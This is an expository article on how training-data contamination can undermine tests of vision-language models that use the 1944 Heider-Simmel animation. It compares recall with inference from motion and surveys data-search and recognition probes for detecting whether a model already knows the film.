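# Training-data contamination when testing language models on the Heider-Simmel film

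## The 1944 film, its standard story and how both reached training data

The Heider-Simmel film is a silent black-and-white animation, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a box with a door. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made it at Smith College to study how people perceive behaviour. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) reported that almost all viewers saw the shapes as living beings with motives. In the film's standard story, the large triangle is a bully, and the small triangle and the circle are a couple, or friends, who escape it.

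A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of existing text. One way to test whether a model can read intentions from motion is to show it the 1944 film and ask what happened. However, the standard story has been in print for some eighty years, so the model may have already learned it from its training data. Training data is contaminated when it includes the test material or its expected answers, and a good answer then need not show the ability tested.

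### What happens in the film

Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard, laid them on a translucent glass plate and filmed them through a mirror underneath, moving them a little between exposures. They divided the action into twelve scenes:

1. The large triangle goes to the box, opens the door, enters and shuts it.
2. The small triangle and the circle arrive and move about near the door.
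3. The large triangle comes out towards the small one.
4. The triangles fight and the large one wins. Meanwhile the circle goes into the box.
5. The large triangle follows it in and closes the door.
6. Inside, the large triangle chases the circle, while the small triangle moves along the outer wall to the door.
7. The small triangle opens the door, the circle gets out, and the two of them close it.
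8. The large triangle seems to try to leave but fails to open the door. Outside, the other two move in circles and touch several times.
9. The large triangle opens the door and emerges.
10. It chases the pair twice around the box.
11. The pair leave the picture.
12. The large triangle hits the walls of the box until they break.

Words like "fight" and "chase" are interpretations of the motion. Heider and Simmel knew this but kept a few such words because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. In scene 4, the large triangle moves fast until it touches the small one, then stops just as the small one starts to move in the same direction. This happens repeatedly, with the large triangle doing most of the hitting, and the small triangle ends up motionless against the wall. In scene 6, the circle stands in a corner, the large triangle approaches suddenly, and the circle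 darts to another corner before they touch. Scene 10 is more ambiguous. The three shapes go round the box without touching, with the large triangle at the back, which could also be seen as two leaders and a follower. Heider and Simmel thought viewers saw a chase there because of the preceding events.

### The three experiments

The viewers were 114 undergraduate women in three groups. Each group saw the film twice and had unlimited time to write. The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened. Thirty-three of them described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. The remaining woman described a triangle entering a rectangle, but she called the triangle "he" towards the end. Nineteen of the 34 told a connected story.

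Most of the figures that later writers quote come from the second group, which had 36 women. Heider and Simmel told them in advance to interpret the movements as actions of persons, and gave them a sealed sheet of ten questions to open after the film.

| Question, in short | Most common answers | Viewers, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What kind of person is the large triangle? | Aggressive, mean, a bully, or a similar term | 35 (97%) |
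| 2. What kind of person is the small triangle? | Brave, defiant, spirited | 17 (47%) |
| | Clever, sly, wary | 13 (36%) |
| 3. What kind of person is the circle? | Frightened, meek, dependent | 27 (75%) |
| | A girl or woman | 22 (61%) |
| 4. Why did the triangles fight? | Two men fought over a woman | 18 (50%) |
| 5. Why did the circle enter the box? | To hide, or to get away from the fight | 33 (92%) |
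| 6. What did the large triangle do in there with the circle, and why? | Chased, cornered or attacked it | 27 (75%) |
| 7. What did the circle do in there, and why? | Fled from the large triangle or shrank from it | 33 (92%) |
| 8. What did the other two do while the large triangle could not get out? | Rejoiced | 8 (22%) |
| 9. Why did the large triangle break the box? | Rage that the pair had escaped | 34 (94%) |
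| 10. What is the story of the film? | No separate count | – |

A viewer could use words from more than one group, so the answers to questions 2 and 3 overlap. For question 9, the paper prints 95% with a question mark, but 34 of 36 is 94%.

The 97% counts women who used at least one of 19 terms, which range from "bully" and "villain" down to "irritable" and "temperamental". Heider and Simmel did not report how many wrote "bully". They had also told this group to see the shapes as persons and then asked what kind of person the triangle was, so the 97% cannot show how many people would describe a bully unprompted. Several questions also reveal part of the plot. Question 4 assumes there was a fight and question 9 assumes the box was broken, which is presumably why the sheet stayed sealed until the film was over.

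The group disagreed about the cause of the fight. Eighteen women described two men fighting over a woman, and three more said the triangles were fighting over the circle but didn't mention romance. Eleven said the large triangle was a bully who attacked for no other reason. Two thought the smaller shapes had teased it, one thought they wanted back a house it had taken from them, and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. But all 36 reported a fight and put the small triangle and the circle on the same side. The standard story keeps these points of agreement and usually leaves out the cause of the fight.

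The standard story also fits what Heider intended when he planned the film. Gottschall (2021), in *Our storytelling nature*, quotes Heider's 1983 autobiography, in which Heider recalled thinking of the two smaller shapes as "a pair of lovers or friends" and of the large triangle as a bully. Because the story matches both his intention and, roughly, what viewers saw, it is the natural answer key and the natural version for later authors to repeat.

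The third group, 44 women, saw the film backwards and answered only questions 1, 2, 3 and 10; their stories varied much more.

### How later writers retell it

*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* (Ratajska, Brown and Chabris, 2020) reports that other publications had cited the 1944 work more than 3,000 times and that many researchers were still using the original film. Authors who cite the work often describe the film in a sentence or two. These descriptions vary in length and accuracy, but they agree closely on who does what to whom.

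Gottschall's article in the British Psychological Society's magazine is the fullest of the accounts compared here. He tells the film as a love story in three acts, which begins with the lovers' arrival and ends with the villain destroying his own house. In *fog*, a paper on software for animating shapes, Liu and Chilton (2026) summarize the film in one clause, "a bigger triangle bullies two smaller shapes". Zamosteanu (2012), in *Computer applications in clinical psychology*, also describes the large triangle as an aggressor. A UC San Diego course page, *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, lists the 1944 percentages for each character (97, 47, 36, 75 and 61), and all five match the 1944 paper.

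Shorter versions of the story keep the theme but leave out the cast. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reduce the film to pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, say that viewers see a fight when one triangle vibrates near another. They also quote a three-year-old whose account of a similar film covers almost the whole second half of the Heider-Simmel plot: the daddy chases the little one round the house, fails to catch him, gets mad and breaks the house. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, mention only that most viewers see agents with social goals.

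Accounts of the film most often omit how Heider and Simmel put their questions. UC San Diego gives neither the size of the group behind its percentages nor the instruction to see the shapes as persons. It also lists only ten of the 19 terms behind the 97%, leaving out "irritable" and "temperamental" among others, which makes the agreement look more specific than it was. Viewers who sympathised with the large triangle are usually left out too, except by Gottschall, who reports that some people take it for the wronged party, or for a harmless oaf under attack by tiny invaders. *Dark, Beyond Deep (2020)* calls the display iconic but raises a doubt, which the standard story tends to hide, about whether viewers respond to the motion or to the size and shape of the characters. In the 1944 film, the biggest shape also does most of the hitting.

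There are plain mistakes too, which a tester can later look for in a model's answers:

- Gottschall writes that all 114 viewers simply had to describe what they saw, which is true of 34. He adds that 97% of the 114 saw a story. In fact 111 of the 114 saw living beings, which is where a second 97% comes from, and only 19 of the first 34 told a connected story.
- Zamosteanu dates the film to 1940, has the box as a square that does not move, and claims that everyone except autistic children sees a social plot. Heider and Simmel tested no children, and one of their students saw almost nothing but geometry.
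- A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Seeing Intention*, has one triangle pushing the other out of the room, an event absent from the scene list, and dates the paper to 1994.
- Liu and Chilton's own recreation has the circle step in to guard the small triangle. In 1944 it was the small triangle that let the circle out of the box.

These nine retellings are a small, unsystematic sample of what must be thousands, but the large triangle is the villain in every one of the nine that gives the film a single plot with a villain.

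### From web pages to a model's answer

All this material is easy to collect. At least two open websites carry the full text of Heider and Simmel's paper, and the film is on YouTube. Gottschall asks his readers to take 90 seconds to watch it, and a blog post, Musings of Aspie's *Interpreting the Heider-Simmel Animation*, gives the same running time. That is a minute shorter than the running time given in the paper, so the online version is presumably cut or sped up, and a tester should record which version the model saw.

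In the main stage of training, developers have a language model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjust its internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. A page that occurs once may have little effect, but a summary that occurs in thousands of wordings shifts those numbers in much the same direction each time. Eventually, a mention of "Heider and Simmel", or just of two triangles, a circle and a box, is enough to make "bully" and "chase" likely words. Developers commonly remove duplicate pages before training, which catches copies of the paper but misses most retellings in different words.

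A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text. In a common design, a second network turns each image into numbers that the language model can process alongside words, and developers train the combination on images paired with text, much of it from the web. Macmillan's page pairs a picture credited to the 1944 paper with a sentence about what people saw. A model trained on enough such pairs can learn to produce the story from a single frame, without using the movement that the test is about.

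Few developers publish a full list of their training documents, so outsiders can seldom confirm that a model was trained on a particular page. But a large model's web training data very likely included some of this material about the 1944 film, so testers should assume contamination unless they have good reason not to.

Contamination does more damage here than in many other tests. If 20 problems leak from an exam of 500 arithmetic problems, the examiner can drop them and grade the rest. The 1944 film is a single item, and its expected answer fits in one sentence that is close to what a grader will look for. A model can give that same sentence whether or not it has used the motion.

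People can also know the answer before taking such a test, and researchers guard against this. *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*, which used a later set of animations, limited its human participants to people who confirmed they had never seen the clips. Musings of an Aspie likewise tells readers to watch the film and write their description before reading anything about it.

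### The Frith-Happé animations

That later set is the main published alternative to the 1944 film. Abell, Happé and Frith introduced it in 2000, and it shows a large red triangle and a small blue one on a framed white background. Zhang and colleagues describe twelve clips, four each of three kinds. In the random clips, the triangles drift about independently. In the goal-directed clips, one triangle acts on or with the other. *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients* lists fighting, following, chasing and dancing. In the last four clips, one triangle tries to influence the other's mind by surprising, coaxing, mocking or seducing it. Zamosteanu describes "Surprise", in which the small triangle knocks at the large one's door, runs off and hides, then startles the large one when it comes out to look.

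The original clips last 34 to 45 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues used a re-edited version of about 20 seconds. Viewers describe what happened in their own words, and raters commonly score each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributes and from 0 to 3 for how well it fits the clip. Some studies use shorter scales, so scores can only be interpreted alongside their maximum. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of 'social' animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports that viewers do not always see what the researchers meant to show, so fit is also less clear-cut than the labels imply.

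These clips are also open to contamination, because their titles and some of their plots are online. Torabian and Grossman, for example, reproduce a still from one with a caption about a mother who persuades her child to go out. But the twelve clips have different expected answers, so memorising one story is not enough to answer them all. Publication also doesn't guarantee a good score. Zhang and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on the set in 2026, and on the four clips about influencing another mind, the models averaged 2.31 out of 5 for intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because other language models scored the answers and the tested models received each clip as a grid of sixteen still frames, which may have left out some of the motion.

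## What would count as recall and what as inference

If a vision-language model is shown the 1944 film and gives the standard story, it could have done so in at least four ways. A tester should write these down before running anything, because it is easy to fit an explanation to almost any result afterwards.

- Recall: the model recognises the film, perhaps from its title or a single frame, and repeats the standard story. It would do so whatever the shapes did.
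- Style cue: triangles near a box with a door look like a Heider-Simmel display, and the model has learned that people describe such displays as stories about people. It therefore gives the shapes motives and feelings, but the cue doesn't tell it the plot.
- General expectations: the model doesn't use any memory of the film. It applies what it has learned about the world and about stories, for example that big parties dominate small ones and that a fight has a villain.
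- Inference: the model works the story out from the motion, meaning who approached, who hit and who fled.

A model's wording may also be evidence of recall. "Warlike" and "power-loving" are unusual words for a triangle, and both are on UC San Diego's public list of the 1944 descriptions.

### What inference requires

Researchers can test for inference by changing the motion in a way that should change the answer, then checking whether it does. Heider and Simmel similarly wrote in 1944 that they aimed to determine how a response depended on what the viewer saw, not whether it was correct.

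A model's answer should also stay the same when only irrelevant details change. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) makes this a requirement for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. A model with a working understanding of how minds cause behaviour should be able to apply it to situations that look very different. So a model that picks out the attacker among moving triangles should also pick it out among squares that move in the same way.

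Using the motion is not quite enough to count as inference, though. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, generated 500 new animations in the style of the 1944 film and trained a neural network, SocialGNN, to label them. In some clips, two shapes pull the same object towards different corners. SocialGNN got the relationship between the shapes wrong in every such test clip, often mistaking it for collaboration. Ying and colleagues suggest that it relied on the two shapes moving together, which also happens when they cooperate. So its answers depended on the motion, but not on the part that distinguishes competition from cooperation. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of shortcut motion-pattern matching, and accept that their own test does not fully rule it out.

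### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, the new animation looks similar to the 1944 film but has a different, unpublished plot. The altered version keeps the 1944 shapes and box but changes the shapes' paths so that they no longer react to each other. In the swapped version, the small triangle does the hitting and the large one runs away.

| Explanation | Original film | New animation | Altered motion | Swapped roles |
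|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Standard story | Standard story, if the model mistakes the clip for the film | Standard story | Large triangle is still the bully |
| Style cue | People with motives, but a vague or unstable plot | The same | The same, even though the shapes ignore each other | People with motives, but no consistent bully |
| General expectations | Something close to the standard story | A conventional plot with the largest shape in charge | A conventional plot with the largest shape in charge | Large triangle is still the bully |
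| Inference | Standard story, with events in the right order | The new plot | Little or no story | Small triangle is the bully |

These are predictions for pure cases. For the original film, recall, general expectations and inference all lead to roughly the same answer.

If the tester swaps the roles so that the small triangle attacks, a model that infers from the clip will identify the small triangle as the bully. A model that relies on recall or on general expectations will still name the large one, so the swap cannot distinguish between those two. To do that, the tester needs characters that look nothing like the shapes in the 1944 film, such as a large star and a small star, with the small one attacking. A model that relies on general expectations will still name the large star, while one that relies on recall will have no stored story to repeat, unless something else in the clip resembles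 the film.

Success on a new animation shows that a model can infer a story from motion, but not that it did so for the 1944 film. The model may still have recalled that film's story, because recall is enough to answer the question.

### What direct evidence exists

A search of preprints, PubMed and the open web found no study that tests current models on both the 1944 film and matched new, altered or role-swapped versions. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. The table therefore lists predictions about the film rather than results.

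The nearest thing is a control experiment by Zhang and colleagues on the Frith-Happé clips. They gave four of their nine models each clip in three forms: sixteen frames in order, the same frames in reverse order, and one still from the middle. They did not tell the models about the reversal, but they did say that the still came from a short silent animation. The average scores for attributed intention, out of 5, were:

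| Kind of clip | Frames in order | Frames reversed | One still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing another mind | 2.65 | 2.56 | 1.96 |
| Goal-directed | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.48 |

With a single still, the models got about three quarters of the full score on the clips about influencing another mind. Zhang and colleagues offer one possible reading, that much of the score comes from the look of the display, which is what we would expect if the models were using a style cue. This is plausible for the overall level of the scores, but the still was much less help in telling the clips apart. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.48 points with a still and 1.67 with sixteen frames in order. The extra frames raised the score for the clips about influencing another mind and lowered it for those where the triangles only drifted. This is some evidence that the models used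 more than the style cue, although the extra frames could also have helped them recognise a published clip.

The results for the reversed frames are harder to interpret. Reversal barely changed the scores, which counts against inference if the reversed clips tell a different story. In 1944, the women who saw the film backwards gave more varied accounts. But Zhang and colleagues report no human scores for their reversed clips, so it isn't clear how much the answers should have changed. They also ran each control only once per model and clip, so small differences in the table mean little.

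Ying and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on new animations. It did worse than people at identifying the goals and relationships in the clips, and its answers correlated only moderately with human ones (below 0.6). But they didn't give it the 1944 film, so we can't tell whether it would have done better on a famous animation than on an unknown one. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also several generations old now.

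### The objection from human story knowledge

People also bring learned stories to the film. Gottschall argues in The Psychologist that viewers impose order on its chaos, typically by sorting the shapes into victims, villains and heroes. If people interpret the film this way, it seems unfair to call it cheating when a model does the same.

This is a good objection to counting all prior knowledge as recall. It doesn't remove the distinction, because general knowledge still has to respond to what is on the screen. A program called SIMPLE, which Ying and colleagues built as a model of human judgement, shows how the two fit together. SIMPLE starts with hypotheses about what each shape wants, how it regards the other and how strong it is. It simulates the motion that each hypothesis would produce and compares the result with the actual trajectories. Then it weighs the hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

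P(h | s) ∝ P(s | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and s is the observed motion. P(h) is how plausible the hypothesis was before anything moved, and it reflects general expectations. P(s | h) is how well the hypothesis fits the motion, and in SIMPLE it shrinks exponentially as the simulated paths get further from the real ones. The product is proportional to the plausibility of the hypothesis after seeing the clip.

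Suppose a viewer initially thinks the large triangle is nine times as likely as the small one to be the attacker, then sees a clip whose motion is 50 times as likely if the small triangle is attacking. The odds are now 50 to 9 in favour of the small triangle, a probability of about 85%. The viewer gets the right answer despite a strong prejudice about size. In pure recall, the motion would not affect the odds, so the viewer would still name the large triangle as the attacker, however strong the evidence against it.

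People seem to update in this way. Torabian and Grossman describe a line of studies in which motion alone made objects seem alive. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, 200 participants judged 100 of the new clips, with 20 people per clip, and labelled the two shapes as friendly, neutral or adversarial. They were right 89% of the time. If they had seen a villain in every clip, they would have been right about 38% of the time, assuming that these 100 clips had the same mix of relationships as the full set of 500. They also picked the correct goal for each shape 78% of the time. Choosing from a list is easier than telling a story freely, so these results are compatible with Gottschall's point that people see different stories in the same film. But when the motion conflicted with their story knowledge, participants clearly relied on the motion.

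A model should lose marks for reporting a bully when the clip shows two shapes carrying a ball together, but not for predicting one beforehand.

### When several explanations are true at once

More than one of the four explanations can also apply to the same answer. A model might recognise the film, recall the characters and infer the order of events from the frames. Or a style cue might lead it to treat the shapes as people before it infers who is chasing whom. Such answers combine recall and inference, so they can't be classed as only one or the other.

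A better question is how strongly the motion has to favour another story before the model switches to it. By Bayes' rule, the viewer in the example switches once the motion favours the other story by more than 9 to 1. A model that started at a million to one in favour of the standard story would, in practice, look the same as one that ignored the motion. A single swapped clip can only show whether the model switched, so finding the switching point would take a series of clips in which the small triangle does more and more of the hitting. The tester could then compare that point with the one for people.

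### Why a poor answer does not show that the training data was clean

A model can have the standard story in its training data and still answer badly, for several reasons. Failing to give the story therefore does not show that the model never learned it.

The model may not see the motion well enough to connect it with anything it has learned. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested whether video models could track identical-looking objects that can be told apart only by their movement. All the leading models tested, including Google's Gemini-3-Pro, scored at or near chance. One model, Molmo2, scored above 90% after further training to write out the objects' trajectories before answering, so newer models may well have overcome the problem. The figures in the 1944 film are also easier to follow because they differ in shape or size.

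The layout of the frames can change a model's answers even when its training data stays the same. A model that understands the Frith-Happé clips should attribute the most intention to the clips about influencing another mind, less to the goal-directed ones and the least to the random ones. None of the nine models produced that order when Zhang and colleagues laid out the sixteen frames in a plain grid, but five did when the researchers numbered the frames.

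In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark*, Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on 100 two-choice questions about short scenes with the characters and box from the 1944 film. The model got all 100 right from written descriptions of the scenes, but only 64 from video frames, compared with the 50 expected from guessing. They could not rule out that the whole text of the benchmark was in the training data. If it was, a tester who looked only at the video score would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't. The perfect text score doesn't prove contamination either, because the written descriptions state the action explicitly.

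The prompt also affected the score. Before Chemburkar and colleagues told GPT-4V to treat the shapes as people, it scored only 90 from text, partly because it refused to answer several questions. A model that replies "these are only triangles" may still be able to recall the film.

Contamination can also cause wrong answers. A model that has memorized the standard story of the film can give that story for a new animation in which the shapes cooperate. It can also get the film itself wrong by repeating a mistake from a retelling.

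A poor answer doesn't rule out inference either. SIMPLE works from trajectories and has no stored account of the film, yet it identified only 59% of the goals correctly when two shapes' goals required the same object to be in different places, compared with 76% for people. The tester has to check whether a model has a stored account of the film by asking a separate question whose answer doesn't depend on what the model can see.

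## Checking whether a model already knows the film

A tester can learn a good deal about what a model knows of the film before showing it any animation. The most direct way is to search the training data, but few developers publish theirs. When the data is unpublished, the tester has to infer this from the model's answers.

### Searching the training data

*Olmo 3* presents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose training data, code and weights are all public. The paper names two other such models, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus.

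These collections run to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a search tool has to sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) did this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text starting there. For "the big triangle chases the small triangle", the sorted word positions are 2, 4, 6, 1, 5, 7, 3. The two occurrences of "triangle", at positions 7 and 3, are next to each other in the list. All occurrences of a phrase are grouped this way, so the tool can count them by finding only the first and last entries that begin with it. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) estimates that this takes about 80 disk reads in a text of a trillion tokens.

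infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists free indexes of several open collections, including the full training data of Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 models, about 3.2 billion documents. A tester could count retellings like this:

1. Count "Heider and Simmel", "Heider & Simmel" and "Heider-Simmel" separately and add up the results. Spelling matters: *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the same tool to count medical terms, notes that capital letters and a leading space change the count.
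2. Retrieve the matching documents and remove duplicates, because the tool counts every occurrence and one page may use the names ten times.
3. Read a random sample of about 100 and note how many tell the plot and who the villain is. Many will only cite the paper in a reference list.

The tool can search for "Heider and Simmel" near "aggressive", but this search can't reliably replace reading the documents. When a word has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates the count from a subset of documents, and the estimate can be zero even when the words do occur together.

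No one seems to have published a count of retellings. A high count would show that the model had many chances to learn the standard story, but not that it learned it. Phrase searches miss reworded retellings, and these indexes contain no pictures or video, so a low count would be much weaker evidence of the model's exposure.

The usual measure of contamination can also miss paraphrases. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, cut each test question into overlapping 50-character strings and calculated the share that occur somewhere in the collection. They called a question clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was 80% or more. This method would catch a copy of the 1944 paper, but a question about the film could count as clean even if the collection contained a thousand retellings in different words.

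*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that finds similar wording as well as exact matches. It represents words as vectors, so "bronze medals" counts as a fairly close match for "gold medal" (about 0.62, where 1 is identical). The paper reports that this search finds contamination that exact search misses. However, "large" and "small" occur in similar contexts and probably have similar vectors, so a search for the film's large triangle attacking the small one may return text about a small triangle attacking a large one.

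When a model's training data is secret, searching open collections is a rough substitute for searching the data itself, since most developers draw on the same web crawls. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* offers exact search of the seven monthly snapshots from January to July 2025 of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If retellings of the film are common there, a model trained on web text from that period was probably trained on some of them.

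The tester can also start from a model's answer and search for its wording in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows the documents that contain them. According to the software blogger Simon Willison, Ai2 says the tool works with Olmo 3. A match between a whole clause about the door and a page about Heider and Simmel would be much stronger evidence that the model already knew the film than a match on "the large triangle", which could come from any geometry lesson. Even so, Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer.

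Showing that training data caused a model's answers requires an experiment on the model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes one on social reasoning in general. The researchers estimated how strongly 5.68 million training documents had influenced Olmo 3's answers on four benchmarks. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary texts, and its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random texts of the same category. Researchers could make a model unlearn retellings of the 1944 film in the same way and check whether it still tells the standard story. This would be expensive and would only work on an open model.

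### Asking about the film without showing it

Asking the model takes much less work. The tester turns off web search, opens a new conversation and asks what happens in the animated film that Heider and Simmel made in 1944. A model that gives the standard story has learned it from text, since it has no other source. As a control, the tester should also ask about a film with the same shapes and box by two invented psychologists. Some models will make up a plot, and if that plot also has a bully, the first answer is weaker evidence that the model knows the real film.

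The next prompt describes the film without its title or any names, for example: "In a silent black-and-white animation, two triangles of different sizes and a circle move around a box with a door. What happens?" If the output names the film, the model has recognised the film from the description alone. If the output only contains a story about a big triangle chasing two small shapes, the story could come from recall or from general expectations.

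The most useful details for this check are ones few people would guess, such as the large triangle getting shut in the box or breaking its walls at the end. To find out how often a model would invent such details anyway, the tester can ask the same question about two squares of different sizes and a hexagon near a ring with a gap. If the box gets broken in 40 of 50 stories and the ring in only 1 of 50, the difference would be hard to explain without some memory of the film.

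These questions should come before any pictures, because models often recognize a film better from text than from images. *Are Multimodal LLMs Movie Buffs?* (Bretti, Mettes and van Noord, 2026) tested four small vision-language models on picking the director, genre, budget and country of thousands of films. The models averaged 36 to 42 points out of 100 when given text such as the title and cast, and 21 to 27 when given only a video clip. Some of the difference will come from ordinary reasoning rather than recall, since a cast list gives clues to a film's country.

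### Asking which film a frame comes from

A single frame has no motion in it, so a model that can say where the frame comes from must be using something it learned earlier. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DIS-CO*, turned this into a method for finding out whether a vision-language model had trained on a given film. It has five steps:

1. Choose two groups of films. One group came out in 2022 or earlier, so the models may have trained on them. The other came out after the models' training data ended in October 2023.
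2. Take 140 frames from each film. In 100 of them the main characters appear, and the other 40 are "neutral" frames of landscapes, objects or minor characters. With 100 films, that makes 14,000 frames.
3. Show the model one frame and ask it to name the film in its own words, with no list to choose from.
4. In a separate query, give the model only a written description of the same frame and ask again. Discard the frames it gets right both ways, because it may not have needed the picture.
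5. Compare what is left with the score on the new films.

Steps 3 to 5 are there to separate recognition from guessing. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4o did on the neutral frames.

| How GPT-4o had to answer | Older films | New films |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from four titles | 72.1% | 41.0% |
| Name the film from a description | 12.8% | 0.1% |
| Name the film from the frame | 33.8% | 0.2% |
| The same, minus frames it also named from the description | 22.6% | 0.2% |

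Multiple choice would have been misleading, because GPT-4o picked the right title for 41% of frames from films it could not have seen, when blind guessing gives 25%. When it had to supply the title itself, it almost never identified these films, so its 33.8% on frames from older films can't be luck. The other three large models scored between 17.6% and 20.9% on the same frames. All four models are old by now, and current ones may do better.

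Duarte and colleagues also showed ten people 200 of the frames. They named 19.0% of the neutral frames from films they had seen and 2.3% from films they hadn't. The researchers take this gap as a sign that the models had trained on the films themselves. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model could also have learned a film's look from trailers and stills, which mostly didn't exist yet for the new films. The distinction hardly matters for the Heider-Simmel film, since captioned stills contaminate the test too.

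The DIS-CO method needs two changes for the 1944 film. The descriptions in DIS-CO leave out most of what is in each frame, but "a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle outside a rectangle with an open flap" covers nearly everything in a frame of this film. If the tester discards every frame whose film the model can also name from a description, there might be none left. The tester should keep these frames and report the scores for both frames and descriptions, since naming the film from a description is also a sign of contamination.

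The second change is to the comparison group. The Heider-Simmel film is probably the best known of its kind, so a model may name it whenever it is shown triangles near a box. New feature films don't control for this, so the tester needs frames from a new animation with similar shapes and a similar box. If a model names Heider and Simmel for 18 of 20 real frames and 17 of 20 lookalikes, it has recognised the style. If it names them for only 2 of the 20 lookalikes, it has recognised the film's own pictures.

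Another useful check is to give the model a single frame and ask for the plot. In scene 2 the small triangle and the circle have only just arrived, so if a model is given one frame from that scene and describes a broken box, it did not get that detail from the picture.

### Comparing what retellings repeat with what they leave out

The next check is this reference's own suggestion and seems to have no published results. The tester asks some questions about details that retellings repeat, and others about details that are just as visible in the film but that short retellings leave out. A model that watches the film should do well on both kinds, while one that relies on retellings should do well only on the first.

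| Kind of detail | Question | Answer | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often retold | Does one shape attack the others, and if so, which? | Yes, the large triangle | 4 |
| Often retold | Which shapes, if any, leave the picture together? | The small triangle and the circle | 11 |
| Often retold | What happens to the box at the end? | The large triangle breaks its walls | 12 |
| Usually left out | What happens before the second shape appears? | The large triangle enters the box and shuts the door | 1 |
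| Usually left out | When the circle comes out of the box, who closes the door? | The small triangle and the circle together | 7 |
| Usually left out | How many times do the shapes go round the box before two of them leave? | Twice | 10 |

The answers follow Heider and Simmel's scene list. Because the online version is shorter, the tester should check each answer against the copy the model will see. A real test needs more than three questions of each kind, and the twelve scenes should supply about ten. The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, because a phrase like "when the circle comes out of the box" gives away part of the plot.

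The first question in the second group is particularly useful. Gottschall's retelling starts with the couple's arrival, so a model that relies on it may say the film opens with them.

The tester should ask every question twice, first with only the film's title and then with the film itself. If the model misses the details left out of retellings when given the title but gets them right when given the film, it took them from the film. If it already gets them right from the title, it has probably learned the scene list from the 1944 paper, and these questions can't show whether it used the film. If it gets only the often-retold details right even when given the film, it is probably drawing on text.

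That last result may also have occurred because the left-out details are harder to see, while general expectations are enough to guess that the biggest shape is the attacker. So people who have never heard of the film should answer the questions too, and the tester should drop any left-out detail that they miss much more often than the retold ones. Where the training data is public, the tester can also search it to confirm that a detail is rare in retellings.

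Mistakes can be better evidence than correct answers that a model already knows the film. A model that reports once that one triangle pushes the other out of the room, as in Macmillan's figure, may have misread the frames, but if it does so in most runs, and also when given only the title, it almost certainly got this from text. A wrong date for the film, such as 1940 or 1994, can't come from the moving shapes.

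### Statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data

Researchers have also tried to detect training texts from the probabilities that a model gives to their words. They call these tests membership inference attacks. Because training makes a text more probable to the model, a text it has seen should surprise it less than a similar one it hasn't. Duarte and colleagues describe a well-known version, Min-K%, which looks only at the most surprising tokens:

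score(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens i in E

Here x is the text, E is the set of the k% of its tokens with the lowest probability under the model, and |E| is the number of tokens in E. An unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability, which lower the score. A score above some threshold therefore suggests that the text was in the training data.

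*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that, under more rigorous conditions, existing tests do no better than random guessing at detecting whether a text was used in the main stage of training, largely because a model typically sees each text only once among a vast number of others. The tests work much better on the smaller sets of texts that developers use for later fine-tuning. Newer methods that test whole collections of documents at once, or use stronger attacks, may do better.

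Tests on images have done no better. Duarte and colleagues tried one on two open models and measured how often it ranked a film from the older group above one from the newer group. The test scored 0.48 on neutral frames and 0.55 on frames with main characters, where chance is 0.5. Asking for the film's name scored 0.93 and 0.99, averaged over four models.

Some earlier successes may also be illusory. Duarte and colleagues cite warnings that many of these tests compare older texts with newer ones and end up detecting a text's age. Comparing the 1944 paper with a newly written summary would have the same problem, since a test could tell them apart by their prose style.

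These tests aren't worth running for this film, because even a perfect one would show only whether a model trained on a particular text, not whether it already knows the story. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and that a paraphrase can preserve the information without matching the original. A model could have trained on none of the nine retellings compared earlier and still have trained on the same story in many other texts.

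### What a tester can conclude

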